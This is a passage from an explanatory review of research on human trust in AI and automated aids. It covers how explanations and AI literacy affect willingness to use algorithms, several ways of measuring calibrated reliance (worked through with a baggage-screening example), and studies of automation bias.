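Two further experiments tested whether this affects people's willingness to use the algorithm. Some participants saw a simple diagram of the diagnosis, in which the algorithm compares a photograph of a mole with libraries of benign and cancerous moles and then reports a low or high risk. In one experiment, the average understanding rating for the algorithm was 4.20 without the diagram and 5.71 with it. Participants were more willing to use the doctor than the algorithm by 0.57 points without the diagram, but by only 0.01 with it. In the other, the diagram also brought the understanding ratings for the doctor and the algorithm close together, but the difference in willingness only fell from 1.08 points to 0.58. Feeling that they understand an algorithm makes people more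 willing to use it, but doesn't remove all their reluctance.

The researchers also advertised a skin cancer app on Google. When the advertisement mentioned that the algorithm compared the shape, size and colour of moles, 6.36% of views led to a click, compared with 3.29% when it didn't. A few words of explanation can therefore attract people outside a laboratory, although people may have clicked only out of curiosity, and Google may not have shown the two versions to similar people.

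Cadario and colleagues welcome these effects because medical algorithms often outperform doctors. But the diagram didn't show how accurate the algorithm was or which moles it would get wrong. The same diagram could describe an algorithm that was wrong half the time, and would presumably make people more willing to use that one too.

### Does more knowledge bring more trust?

Studies disagree on whether people who know more about AI, or about a particular system, trust or use it more. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who knew less about AI were usually more willing to use it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) found that people with a moderate background in AI followed its advice most often. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) found that railway signallers'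 trust in a system tended to be higher when they understood it better. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Madhavan) found that students trusted an X-ray aid more if they had read about it first.

The studies differ in what they counted as knowledge and which outcome they measured. The correlations for Tully and colleagues were calculated from their published test statistics.

| Study | Participants | Knowledge | Outcome | Result |
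|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues, Study 4 | 1,006 US adults | Score on a 25-question test about AI | Preference for AI over a person on five tasks | Correlation of −.32 |
| Tully and colleagues, Study 5 | 1,000 online participants | Score on a 17-question test about AI | Readiness to adopt AI | Correlation of −.07 |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Index of knowledge, familiarity and experience | Changing an answer after advice from AI | 20% at the lowest background, 25% at the peak, 16% at the highest |
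| Balfe and colleagues | 21 railway signallers | Signallers' own ratings of their understanding | Intervening in the automation's work | Those who intervened least reported more understanding and more trust |
| Madhavan | 40 students | Background information or none | Trust in an X-ray aid | 6.90 with information, 5.59 without |

Willingness to use AI differs from trust in it. In Study 5, people with lower scores rated AI as less capable and feared it more, yet they were slightly more willing to adopt it. Tully and colleagues attribute this to awe. Someone who doesn't know how a program without a sense of humour could write a funny story may find it magical, and want to use it for that reason. In Study 7, they gave one group tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, and another group related tasks that don't, such as checking facts for a news outlet.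 On a seven-point scale, preference for AI was 0.12 points lower for each extra correct answer on the test in the first group, and 0.08 points higher in the second. Finding a knife in an X-ray image is closer to checking facts than to writing an editorial, so if this explanation is right, a screener who knows more about AI should be more willing to use the aid.

In *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, Inouzhe Valdes (2026) reanalysed Study 3, in which 401 people reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool. People with lower scores were clearly more likely to have tried the less common tools, such as image generators and meditation apps. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the link was weak and was significant only with some sets of control variables.

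Careless answers could produce the same pattern. Most participants (65% to 78%, depending on the tool) had never used the less common tools, so anyone who clicked at random would look like an unusually keen user and also score badly on the test. Answers about writing assistants were more varied, so random clicking would have distorted them less. Carelessness is unlikely to explain all of Tully and colleagues' results, because in their study of students the link remained after they excluded everyone who failed an attention check. But they measured people's knowledge without changing it, so they can't show that learning about AI would make anyone less willing to use it.

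To measure behaviour, Horowitz and Kahn showed participants partly or wholly obscured aircraft for a few seconds and asked whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. An AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave advice, and participants could change their answer. Reliance on AI rose and then fell as background knowledge of AI increased, which Horowitz and Kahn interpret as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate what they know. On their account, complete novices are wary of AI, people with some background rely on it too much, and those with the most background rely on it about as much as they should.

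The evidence for the fall at the top is thin. The 16% appears to be the fitted curve's value at an index of 1, but nobody in the sample scored above 0.86. At 0.86 the published equation gives about 19%, roughly the same as for complete novices. More switching also doesn't mean more over-reliance, because the experimenters made the advice right or wrong at random. A better test is whether people switched when they should have. Among people who had done poorly in the practice rounds, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. Knowledge may therefore have helped them choose which advice to follow, whatever its effect on how much they followed.

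Balfe and colleagues studied railway signallers who had each spent at least five years working with a system that sets train routes automatically. A researcher watched each signaller for 90 minutes, recording his activity every five seconds. The study then compared how much signallers at the same workstation intervened. The eight who intervened least agreed more strongly than the five who intervened most with statements such as "I trust ARS" (the system's name) and "I understand how ARS works". The two groups' ratings of the system's competence did not differ significantly. All the signallers agreed that it performed well in normal conditions, which left little room for their ratings to differ.

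The groups were small, and the researchers made many comparisons. With 19 statements and three kinds of activity, about three differences should reach significance by chance, and they found nine. A larger problem is that nobody tested whether the signallers actually understood the system. Signallers who understand it well may intervene less because they can foresee that it will choose the right route. But signallers who seldom intervene may also come to feel that they understand it, because they seldom try to predict what it will do and so seldom find out that they were wrong.

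Madhavan's experiment is the only one of the four in which the researcher controlled what people knew about a system. Students looked for knives in 400 X-ray images with an aid that was 70% reliable for half of the images and 90% reliable for the other half. Some had read about how the aid was developed and what it did, along with a warning that its credibility was not yet established. This information did not include how often the aid was right, but it raised trust by 1.31 points, compared with 0.95 points for increasing the aid's reliability from 70% to 90%.

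The background information increased reliance only on the weaker version of the aid. Students given the information accepted 74% of that version's "no knife" verdicts, compared with 63% for the others. Madhavan calls this more appropriate use, and it may have been. Only a fifth of the bags contained a knife, so if the weaker version was equally accurate on bags with and without knives, its "no knife" verdicts were right about 90% of the time and its "knife" verdicts only 37% of the time. The effect of the information on how often students followed "knife" verdicts fell just short of significance (p = .07). The students may have relied on the aid more sensibly, but they could not have learned from the information which verdicts to trust.

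The results conflict less if we separate how well people feel they understand a system from how much they know when tested. The signallers who trusted their system more also felt that they understood it, and Madhavan suggests that the background information made students feel more understanding and control. People who scored higher on tests of general knowledge about AI, however, were more willing to use it for some tasks and less willing for others. On this evidence, the feeling of understanding raises trust, and people can have that feeling without the knowledge.

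### Explanations without information

In 1978, Ellen Langer and colleagues reported an experiment in which someone asked to jump the queue at a photocopier. When the request was for five copies, 60% of people agreed if given no reason, and 94% agreed if told that the person was in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", an empty reason of the kind psychologists call placebic. When the request was for 20 copies, the empty reason worked no better than no reason, so people seem to pay more attention to a reason when more is at stake.

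In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested placebic explanations in an experiment where thirty people tried a prototype that recommended food. One group received real explanations of the recommendations, another received placebic ones and a third received none. Placebic explanations produced similar levels of trust to real ones. With so few people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it doesn't show that the two kinds work equally well. It does suggest that designers can't take a rise in trust as proof that users have understood an explanation. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) gives a related warning about medicine, that the benefits of explainable AI "are not what they appear".

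People may also believe an AI's output because they like it. In Lee (2024), *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, 238 people played an investment game and then read fictitious predictions about their future as investors, supposedly from AI, astrology or a personality test. People who received flattering predictions rated them as more valid and reliable than people who received unflattering ones did. Those who believed the AI predictions also tended to believe the astrological ones. Lee calls this "rational superstition", though the same correlation would appear if some people rated everything generously.

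Language models make the problem harder because they produce fluent explanations whether or not their answers are right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer, which users normally don't see. Human confidence is how likely a reader thinks the answer is to be correct, judging from the model's words alone.

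Steyvers and colleagues define two gaps between the model's confidence in its answers and the reader's confidence in them. The calibration gap is the difference in how well each matches the model's accuracy. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It assigns 90% confidence to 50 of its answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% confidence to the other 50, of which 15 are right. Its confidence matches its accuracy in both sets. A reader who finds every answer equally convincing might put the chance of each being right at 85%, although only 60 are. If someone told her that the model was right 60% of the time, she could close the calibration gap by lowering all her estimates to 60%, but the discrimination gap would remain because she still couldn't tell which answers were more likely to be right.

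In the experiments, 301 people judged answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o to trivia questions and to multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. One possible remedy is to change the wording to reflect the model's own confidence, which narrowed both gaps.

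The researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Current models are far more accurate. A reader who is 85% confident in everything would overestimate a model that is right 60% of the time and underestimate one that is right 95% of the time. With either model, she might still prefer a long answer to a short one for no good reason.

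### Misjudging one's own work with AI

People who work with AI may misjudge their own performance as well as the system's. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (2025), Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. The participants got about three more right than a comparison population had without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four. People who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their scores less accurately. This seems to conflict with Horowitz and Kahn's account, in which the people with the most background know when to question an AI.

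The research organisation METR found a similar error among professionals in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards estimated that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown may no longer hold. The programmers' misjudgement is more relevant here, because they had just done the work themselves and still got the direction of the effect wrong.

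*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests one reason for such errors. People may feel that they know information they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. The essay predicts that these illusions will grow as answers become easier to obtain. If so, a screener who has worked with the aid for a year might believe she can spot knives that she would miss without it, and her confidence in her own ability would be a poor guide to how much she should trust the aid.

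### When is trust without understanding justified?

People often trust things they don't understand, and are often right to. In the survey reported in *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change*, over 40% of participants thought they could explain why medical drugs are effective, compared with over 70% for climate change or healthy nutrition. Many patients presumably take medicines they know they couldn't explain. Even doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain.

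Some philosophers want to judge medical AI in the same way. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote describes this position, reliabilism, as the view that accuracy matters more than explainability. Its supporters argue that if doctors may use a drug because trials show that it works, they should be able to use an algorithm on the same kind of evidence. Cadario and colleagues' findings help this argument, because patients who reject an algorithm as a black box may be comparing it with a doctor they understand less well than they think.

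But the argument justifies trust only where the evidence exists. A drug company has to test its product against an alternative, doctors report side effects after approval, and regulators can withdraw the drug. A patient who knows no chemistry can reasonably trust the drug if she has reason to think these institutions do their job. Horowitz and Kahn, following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, call this "confidence" and reserve "trust" for belief in a particular actor based on knowledge or shared experience.

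The screener has little choice but to trust the aid on this basis, because she gets so little feedback on missed weapons. Testers can measure the aid's misses directly. If they send 300 bags with hidden knives past the aid and it marks every knife, they can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 1% of such knives. To use that result, she needs to know what they tested and that they were independent of the manufacturer.

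The result applies only to knives and bags like those in the test. Once smugglers learn what the aid detects, they can change how they pack a knife, and an old test is then a poor guide to the aid's current performance. Knowing how the aid works helps predict which changes will defeat it, but the screener does not need to know this herself if an engineer does or if testers keep trying new ways of hiding weapons. She does need to know how often the aid gives false alarms, because an aid that marked every bag would also find all 300 knives.

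A bare assurance that someone has tested a system is much weaker evidence. Horowitz and Kahn told some participants that the algorithm had "undergone extensive testing and training" and others that testing was still under way. The assurance raised the rate of switching by less than two percentage points, and it had less effect on people with little general trust in AI. A small response was reasonable, since the assurance included no results.

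General-purpose chatbots are harder to trust on their track record than medicines or X-ray aids. An aspirin tablet has the same active ingredient as the tablets in the trials, but a company can change a chatbot without changing its name. People also use chatbots for tasks they haven't been tested on, and high scores on law exams are weak evidence that a chatbot gives good tax advice. Someone who wants to trust that advice without understanding the model needs a record of its answers to similar tax questions, checked by someone who knows tax law.

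## When is trust well calibrated, and how can one tell?

Even people who know how often a system is right may trust it more or less than its record justifies. Lee and See describe the fit between trust and capability in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See illustrate calibration, the match between trust and capability, with a graph that has the system's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side. Trust is well calibrated anywhere on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and points below it represent distrust, which may lead to disuse.

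Resolution is how far trust rises and falls with capability. On the graph, it is poor if a wide range of capability corresponds to a narrow range of trust. Suppose an airport tries out three aids, which judge 60, 75 and 90 bags in every 100 correctly, and two screeners rate their trust in each aid out of 100. The first gives ratings of 74, 75 and 76, which are right on average but hardly distinguish the worst aid from the best. The second gives 40, 55 and 70, so her resolution is perfect, but she trusts every aid 20 points too little. A researcher who tested both screeners with the middle aid alone would find that the first screener's trust matched its accuracy exactly, and would miss her poor resolution.

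Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions or occasions. A baggage-screening aid might find 95% of guns but only 65% of knives. If guns and knives are equally common, it finds 80% of weapons, and a screener who trusts it to find 80% of each is well calibrated on average. But she trusts it too little with guns and too much with knives. Lee and See call this low functional specificity. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes over time and between situations. If the aid does worse in the holiday season, when people pack their bags more tightly, trust based only on its yearly average will be too high in December.

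### Trust and accuracy have no common scale

Those ratings out of 100 make the comparison look easier than it is. Suppose a screener's average answer on a seven-point trust questionnaire is 5, and the aid is right 70% of the time. Dividing 5 by 7 gives 71%, which would mean she trusts the aid slightly too much. But the scale starts at 1, so she is also four of the six steps from bottom to top, or 67%, which would mean she trusts it slightly too little. Neither conversion is correct, because there is no basis for equating the top score with perfect accuracy.

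Accuracy isn't a complete measure of capability either. If only one bag in ten contains a weapon, an aid that never flags a bag is right 90% of the time.

One solution is to ask screeners how many of the next 100 bags the aid will judge correctly, since a researcher can compare their answers with the aid's record. The study of the calibration gap among readers of language models' answers used percentages this way. But two screeners who both expect 80 correct verdicts may trust the aid to different degrees. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring trust, reliance and capability on ratio scales, which have a true zero, so that 80 is twice as much as 40. This makes arithmetic valid within each scale, but 80 points of trust is still not the same quantity as 80% accuracy.

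Researchers can partly avoid the problem by looking at changes in trust, because whether trust moves in the right direction doesn't depend on how one converts the scales. Yu (2019) varied the performance of a simple decision support system and found that users' trust started at different levels but came to approximate the system's accuracy after a series of interactions. Trust grew when the system was right more than 70% of the time and fell when it was right less often. Judging whether trust ended up at the right level still depends on how one converts the scales.

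The questionnaires also have problems. The most common one in AI research is a checklist of 12 statements that Jiun-Yin Jian and two colleagues published in 2000 for use with automation. Seven statements express trust and five express distrust. Jian's team treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so many researchers reverse the scores on the five distrust statements and average all 12. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues tested the single-scale assumption in *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2024) with 1,485 people who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. A single-scale model fitted their answers poorly, while a model with separate scales for trust and distrust fitted acceptably.

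This affects any attempt to measure calibration. Someone who gives 5 out of 7 to every statement, because she is both confident in the aid and wary of it, averages about 4.2 after the reversal. Someone with no opinion who gives 4 to everything averages 4. Their scores are almost the same, although the wary user may be much more likely to check the aid's work. Scharowski and colleagues recommend treating trust and distrust as separate. Their result doesn't prove that the two are separate feelings, however. Positively and negatively worded statements often form separate groups just because some people agree with most of what they read.

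### A user who only looks calibrated

A researcher can try to avoid these problems by measuring behaviour instead, recording the percentage of cases in which people follow an aid, but this percentage can be misleading too. Suppose an aid gives the right verdict on 80 of 100 bags, and a screener decides whether to search each bag or pass it. She follows the aid on 64 of the 80 bags where it is right and on 12 of the 20 where it is wrong.

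She has followed the aid on 76% of the bags, close to its accuracy of 80%, so her trust looks well calibrated. But she gets only 72 of the 100 bags right. She followed correct advice on 64 and rejected wrong advice on 8, which gave the right answer each time because there are only two possible answers. She would have got 80 right by following the aid on every bag.

Her rate of over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that she followed, which is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Her rate of under-reliance is the share of right advice that she rejected, which is 16 out of 80, or 20%. These two rates and the aid's accuracy determine how well she does:

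share of right answers = accuracy × (1 − under-reliance) + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − over-reliance)

In her case, this is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72.

The overall rate of following is much less informative. Someone who followed the aid on 76 bags could have had as many as 96 right answers if the aid was right on all 76, or as few as 56 if those bags included all 20 where it was wrong. Picking the 76 bags at random would have given about 66. The screener's 72 therefore shows some ability to tell right advice from wrong, but not enough to make her rejections worthwhile, since she gained eight right answers by rejecting wrong advice and lost 16 by rejecting right advice.

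This aid is right four times as often as it is wrong, so her own judgement adds something only if she rejects wrong advice at more than four times the rate she rejects right advice. She rejected 40% of the wrong advice and 20% of the right advice, which is only twice the rate. If the aid were right on 95 bags out of 100, she would have to reject wrong advice at more than 19 times the rate.

Following an aid only as often as it is right isn't a sensible aim. A screener who knows that the aid is right 80% of the time, but can't tell which verdicts are wrong, should follow it on every bag. If she instead follows it on a random 80% of bags and reverses its verdict on the rest, she can expect to be right on only 68% of all bags. Her estimate of the aid's accuracy is perfect in both cases, so the difference comes from how she uses it.

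The example also shows why the average level of trust matters less than being able to tell right advice from wrong. The screener would gain eight right answers if she trusted the aid completely, but 28 if she could tell which of its verdicts were wrong.

### First answers and changes of mind

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the aid's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, most of them published between 2023 and 2025, and found that eight reported this rate. The rate doesn't reflect whether the advice was right, and people can agree with an aid without relying on it. Suppose a baggage screener never looks at the aid and judges 90% of bags correctly on her own. If her mistakes are unrelated to the aid's, she will agree with about 90% of its right verdicts and about 10% of its wrong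 ones, so she will appear to be using it well.

In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants therefore answered on their own before seeing the advice, and could then change their answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers can learn about reliance only when the first answer differs from the advice. When the two match, the participant may have relied on the aid or on herself.

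Suppose the screener's first answers were right on 65 bags, and she never changed an answer that the aid agreed with. Her results might break down like this:

| | Aid right (80 bags) | Aid wrong (20 bags) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer agreed with the aid | 52 right | 7 wrong |
| Disagreed, then switched to the aid's answer | 12 right | 5 wrong |
| Disagreed and kept her own answer | 16 wrong | 8 right |

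The aid improved her score from 65 to 72, because she switched to 12 right answers and five wrong ones. Seven of the 12 wrong verdicts that she followed were mistakes she had already made herself. The usual measures describe this performance in very different ways:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the aid's ÷ all answers | 76/100 = 76% |
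| Switching rate | Switches to the aid's answer ÷ all disagreements | 17/41 = 41% |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to right advice ÷ disagreements where the aid was right | 12/28 = 43% |
| Relative self-reliance | Right answers kept ÷ disagreements where the aid was wrong | 8/13 = 62% |
| Accuracy after disagreement | Right final answers ÷ all disagreements | 20/41 = 49% |

The switching rate has the same weakness as the agreement rate, because it counts good and bad switches alike. The two relative measures, which Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, distinguish between them. Accuracy after disagreement is the easiest measure to interpret in this example. The screener was right in 20 of the 41 disagreements, and she would have been right in 28 if she had switched every time.

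Researchers don't agree on what counts as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis describe a traditional definition, which counts any case of following wrong advice, and a newer one, which counts only cases where the person's first answer was right. Of the 22 experiments, ten used the traditional definition, ten used the newer one, and two measured whether the technology's influence on the user was beneficial or harmful. By the traditional definition, the screener over-relied on 12 of the 20 wrong verdicts, or 60%. By the newer one, she did so in five of the 13 disagreements where the aid was wrong, or 38%. Raees and Papangelis also give a formula that divides such switches by all disagreements, which here gives five out of 41, or 12%. Anyone comparing over-reliance between experiments therefore needs to know what each researcher divided by.

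Asking for a first answer also changes the task, because people may defend an answer once they have committed to it. An airport screener who sees the image and the aid's marks together never gives a first answer. This method therefore measures reliance more clearly, but in a situation less like real use.

Over-reliance is harder to measure when an aid is good, because the aid rarely gives wrong advice. If participants follow 60% of 20 wrong verdicts, that rate has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 92 wrong verdicts. That requires screening about 460 bags if the aid is wrong on 20% of them, but more than 1,800 if it is wrong on 5%. Experimenters can make an aid err more often to save time, but participants may then trust it less than they would trust the real one.

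### Separating willingness from discernment

Signal detection theory, which researchers first developed for tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar, separates how readily someone responds from how well she discriminates. Here, following right advice counts as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm. Across all 100 bags, the screener's hit rate is 80% and her false alarm rate is 60%. Converting both to positions on a standard bell curve and subtracting gives her sensitivity:

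d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.60) = 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59

A d′ of zero would mean that she could not tell right advice from wrong. If her d′ stayed at 0.59 and she could change only how readily she followed the aid, she would do best to follow almost all of its advice, and would get about 80 right answers. With a d′ of 2, she could get about 89.

This measure is the right one for the question, but agreement between the person and the aid can distort it too. The screener who ignored the aid and judged 90% of bags correctly would have a d′ of about 2.6. The d′ of the screener in the example falls from 0.59 to about 0.1 if one counts only the 41 bags on which her first answer differed from the aid's. She was hardly any more likely to switch when the aid was right than when it was wrong, and most of her apparent ability to tell good advice from bad came from her own first answers. The calculation also assumes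 that right and wrong advice vary equally in how convincing they seem, which may not be true.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same information. It defines reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. Reliance is appropriate when this probability equals the ideal decision-maker's; a higher probability is over-reliance, and a lower one is under-reliance.

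Suppose the screener's 41 disagreements with the aid were over 20 tidy bags and 21 crowded ones. The aid was right about all 20 tidy bags, but on the crowded ones she was right 13 times and the aid eight times. An ideal decision-maker would follow the aid on the tidy bags and keep the first answer on the crowded ones, for 85 right answers in all. That decision-maker would switch in 20 of the 41 disagreements, or 49%. The screener switched in 41%, so by this definition she relied on the aid slightly too little, although her over-reliance rate of 60% suggested that she relied on it far too much.

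Guo and colleagues then split her loss in two. An ideal decision-maker limited to 17 switches, the number she made, would use every switch on a tidy bag and get 82 right answers. The difference between 85 and 82 is the reliance loss, which comes from relying too little. The screener got 72, so she lost the other ten answers by switching on the wrong bags, which is the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues express each loss as a share of the most that combining the person and the AI could add. Here that is five answers, the difference between 85 and the 80 she would have got right by always following the aid.

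Guo and colleagues developed this approach because they saw a contradiction in published experiments. People working with an AI often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should rely on it more. Yet when researchers count mistakes in the conventional way, they often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice. Guo and colleagues reanalysed three well-known experiments and report sources of loss in each that the original interpretations had missed.

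Their measure also weights mistakes by how much they matter, whereas the conventional rates count them all equally. Researchers can treat a missed knife as worse than an unnecessary search, and the measure penalises following wrong advice only slightly on bags where the person's own judgement would have been no better.

The disadvantage is that a researcher needs to know a lot. In the example, we knew how often the aid and the screener were right on each kind of bag, but real X-ray images don't fall into two clear categories. If a researcher groups them too crudely, the ideal decision-maker will look worse than it should, and the participants' discrimination loss will look too small.

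Almost all of these measures also assume that advice is either right or wrong and that the user either accepts or rejects it. Raees and Papangelis note that these assumptions often don't fit generative AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for a business plan may keep half of it and rewrite the rest, and there may be no single right answer to compare the result with.

### How weakly trust can track use and performance

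Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, tested whether people with better-calibrated trust perform better with automation. They used an X-ray screening task with an automated aid and measured calibration in three ways: how accurately people estimated the aid's reliability at a given time, and how far their estimates and their trust each changed when its reliability changed.

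None of the three was strongly associated with performance. Together they explained 9% of the variation in how well people did the task and 4% in how well they detected the aid's failures. Only the accuracy of people's estimates was significantly related to either.

The worked example suggests why these links might be weak. If calibration is mainly about averages, it can prevent only the mistakes that come from relying too much or too little overall.

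A US Army study, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), also found a weak link between trust and use. Seventeen Army aviators, with an average of about 2,190 flight hours, did four jobs at once in a simulator: monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. In each of four five-minute trials, they could turn on automation for any of these jobs, and prompts suggested it when their performance slipped. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% in the other two. The aviators answered a questionnaire on their propensity to trust automation before they started, and completed Jian's checklist after each trial.

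People with a higher propensity to trust automation also reported more trust after the trials. But neither measure predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they turned it on themselves, or whether they followed a prompt. Participants were more likely to turn it on for tracking and resource management, which need constant attention, and to follow prompts when their workload was high. Using the automation helped, with scores about one point higher for each extra 10% of the time it was on.

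Ranes and colleagues conclude that questionnaires are not enough to predict use. But with 17 people, a correlation must reach about .48 to be significant, so a study of this size would miss a true correlation of .30 roughly four times in five. The result is good evidence against a strong link between trust and use, but not against a modest one.

The aviators also used the automation about equally at 70% and 90% reliability. This may have been sensible, even though it looks like poor resolution. Someone with four jobs to do might benefit from handing one over at either level, and Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators regarded both as good enough. Reliance doesn't have to rise with reliability if the best choice is the same at both levels. The aviators also had only five minutes to notice the difference.

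Hass's medical screening experiment had a much larger sample. For each of 100 photographs of skin, 244 students decided whether to judge for themselves if it showed cancer or let an automated aid judge it. The aid was right 60% of the time, about as often as untrained people in an earlier study had been on the same images. Trust in the aid just before the task correlated only .14 with use, explaining 2% of the variation. A general questionnaire about trusting automation in various situations explained 3%, and Jian's checklist, reworded to refer to automation in general, did not predict use significantly.

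Trust measured after the task correlated with use at .62. Trust may be a good guide to reliance once people have some experience, but people may also have reported trusting the aid because they had just used it a lot. Use was also strongly and negatively related to students' stated desire to master the task themselves. Together with trust before the task, this desire explained 37% of the variation in use, but Hass measured it afterwards, so students may partly have been explaining what they had done.

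It is hard to say whether the students used the aid appropriately. They used it on about 37% of images, but Hass calculated that they should have used it on 56%, because people in the earlier study had been right less than 60% of the time on 56 of the 100 images. But when the students judged for themselves, they were right 67% of the time. They may have chosen to judge the easier images themselves, or learned from the correct answer that appeared after every choice. If they learned, the earlier group's accuracy was too low to be a good estimate of theirs, and using the aid on fewer than 56% of images was reasonable.

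The design also made calibration difficult for students who avoided the aid, because they saw its verdict only if they had let it decide. A student who gave up on it after three early mistakes would never have found out how it did on the rest. Too little trust can therefore last, while someone who trusts an aid too much keeps seeing its results.

Trust did predict use in Drzakowski's X-ray experiment, where the task was closer to a screener's work than a flight simulator is. How well trust predicts use probably depends on when researchers measure trust, how specific their questions are and what else affects the decision. A general questionnaire given beforehand seems to predict use poorly, so an airport would learn very little by using one to find screeners who rely too much on the aid.

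### Who adjusts to changes in reliability?

People differ widely in how much their trust changes when a system gets better or worse. Lee and See suggested that people who trust readily might be better at adjusting their trust. They cited research on trust between people, which found that those with a high propensity to trust predicted others' trustworthiness better than those with a low propensity.

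Pop (2013), in *Individual differences in the calibration of trust in automation*, tested the suggestion with 176 people, who searched 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons with help from an automated aid of varying reliability. People who expected automation to be trustworthy were more sensitive to both increases and decreases in the aid's reliability. Pop's explanation was that they blamed the aid's errors on the situation rather than on the aid itself.

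A later article with the same title, *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014), reports the same pattern among 225 people. When Pop and colleagues also manipulated what participants believed caused the aid's errors, the difference between people with high and low expectations disappeared. This result is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that explanations of errors matter. It also suggests that people who expect little of automation can learn to adjust their trust as well as anyone else.

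Surprisingly, people who excused an aid's mistakes responded more when it started making more of them. Pop and colleagues propose that blaming outside causes helps people understand when the aid is more or less reliable. If a screener decides that the aid missed a knife because the bag was crowded, she can trust it less with crowded bags and still trust it with tidy ones. If she decides that the aid is simply bad, she has no reason to trust it more when the bags get easier. In Lee and See's terms, her trust has become less specific.

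The explanation is plausible, but the two reports shouldn't count as independent confirmation, because they describe the same task and similar results, and the 225 participants may include the original 176. Greater sensitivity also doesn't guarantee better calibration. Someone whose trust falls from 95 to 75 when an aid's accuracy falls from 80% to 60% has adjusted by the right amount and still trusts it too much. Blaming the situation for an error helps only if the situation caused it. If the aid missed the knife because of a software fault, a screener who blames a crowded bag will go on trusting the aid with tidy bags when she shouldn't. A better test would ask people how much they trusted the aid on each kind of bag and compare their answers with its accuracy on that kind.

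## Why do people follow automated advice that is wrong?

People may follow an aid's wrong advice even when they know how often it errs. One common reason is automation bias, in which people rely on an automated cue instead of searching for information and weighing it themselves. This can lead to errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong cue, as when a baggage screener stops a bag because the aid marked a hairbrush, although the image plainly shows what it is. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the aid gave no cue, as when the screener passes a bag containing an unmarked knife that she would have spotted on her own.

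Linda Skitka and colleagues demonstrated both errors in 1999 with 80 students in a simulated flight task. The students had to watch a set of gauges while doing other work, and some had an aid that announced when a gauge needed attention. They knew that the aid could be wrong even though the gauges were always right. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce, while students without one missed 3%. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students took it about 65% of the time.

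In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues filled a corridor with artificial smoke, set off a fire alarm and had a robot point the way out. All 26 participants followed it, although half had seen the same robot guide them badly a few minutes earlier. They are easier to excuse than Skitka's students, who had reliable gauges in front of them. Robinette's participants had little time to think, and some may have assumed that the university would not let an experiment hurt them.

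### Saving effort

People may follow automated advice because checking it takes work. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning questions, many of which they could discuss with a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some questions and wrong on others. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*, people in the first of three experiments answered about 46% of questions correctly without the chatbot, 71% when it was right and 31% when it was wrong. Those who opened the chat followed over 90% of its right answers and about 80% of its wrong ones.

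The 80% figure overstates the harm. People working alone got 54% of the questions wrong, so the faulty chatbot added about 15 errors per 100 questions. Many of those who followed its wrong answers would have been wrong anyway.

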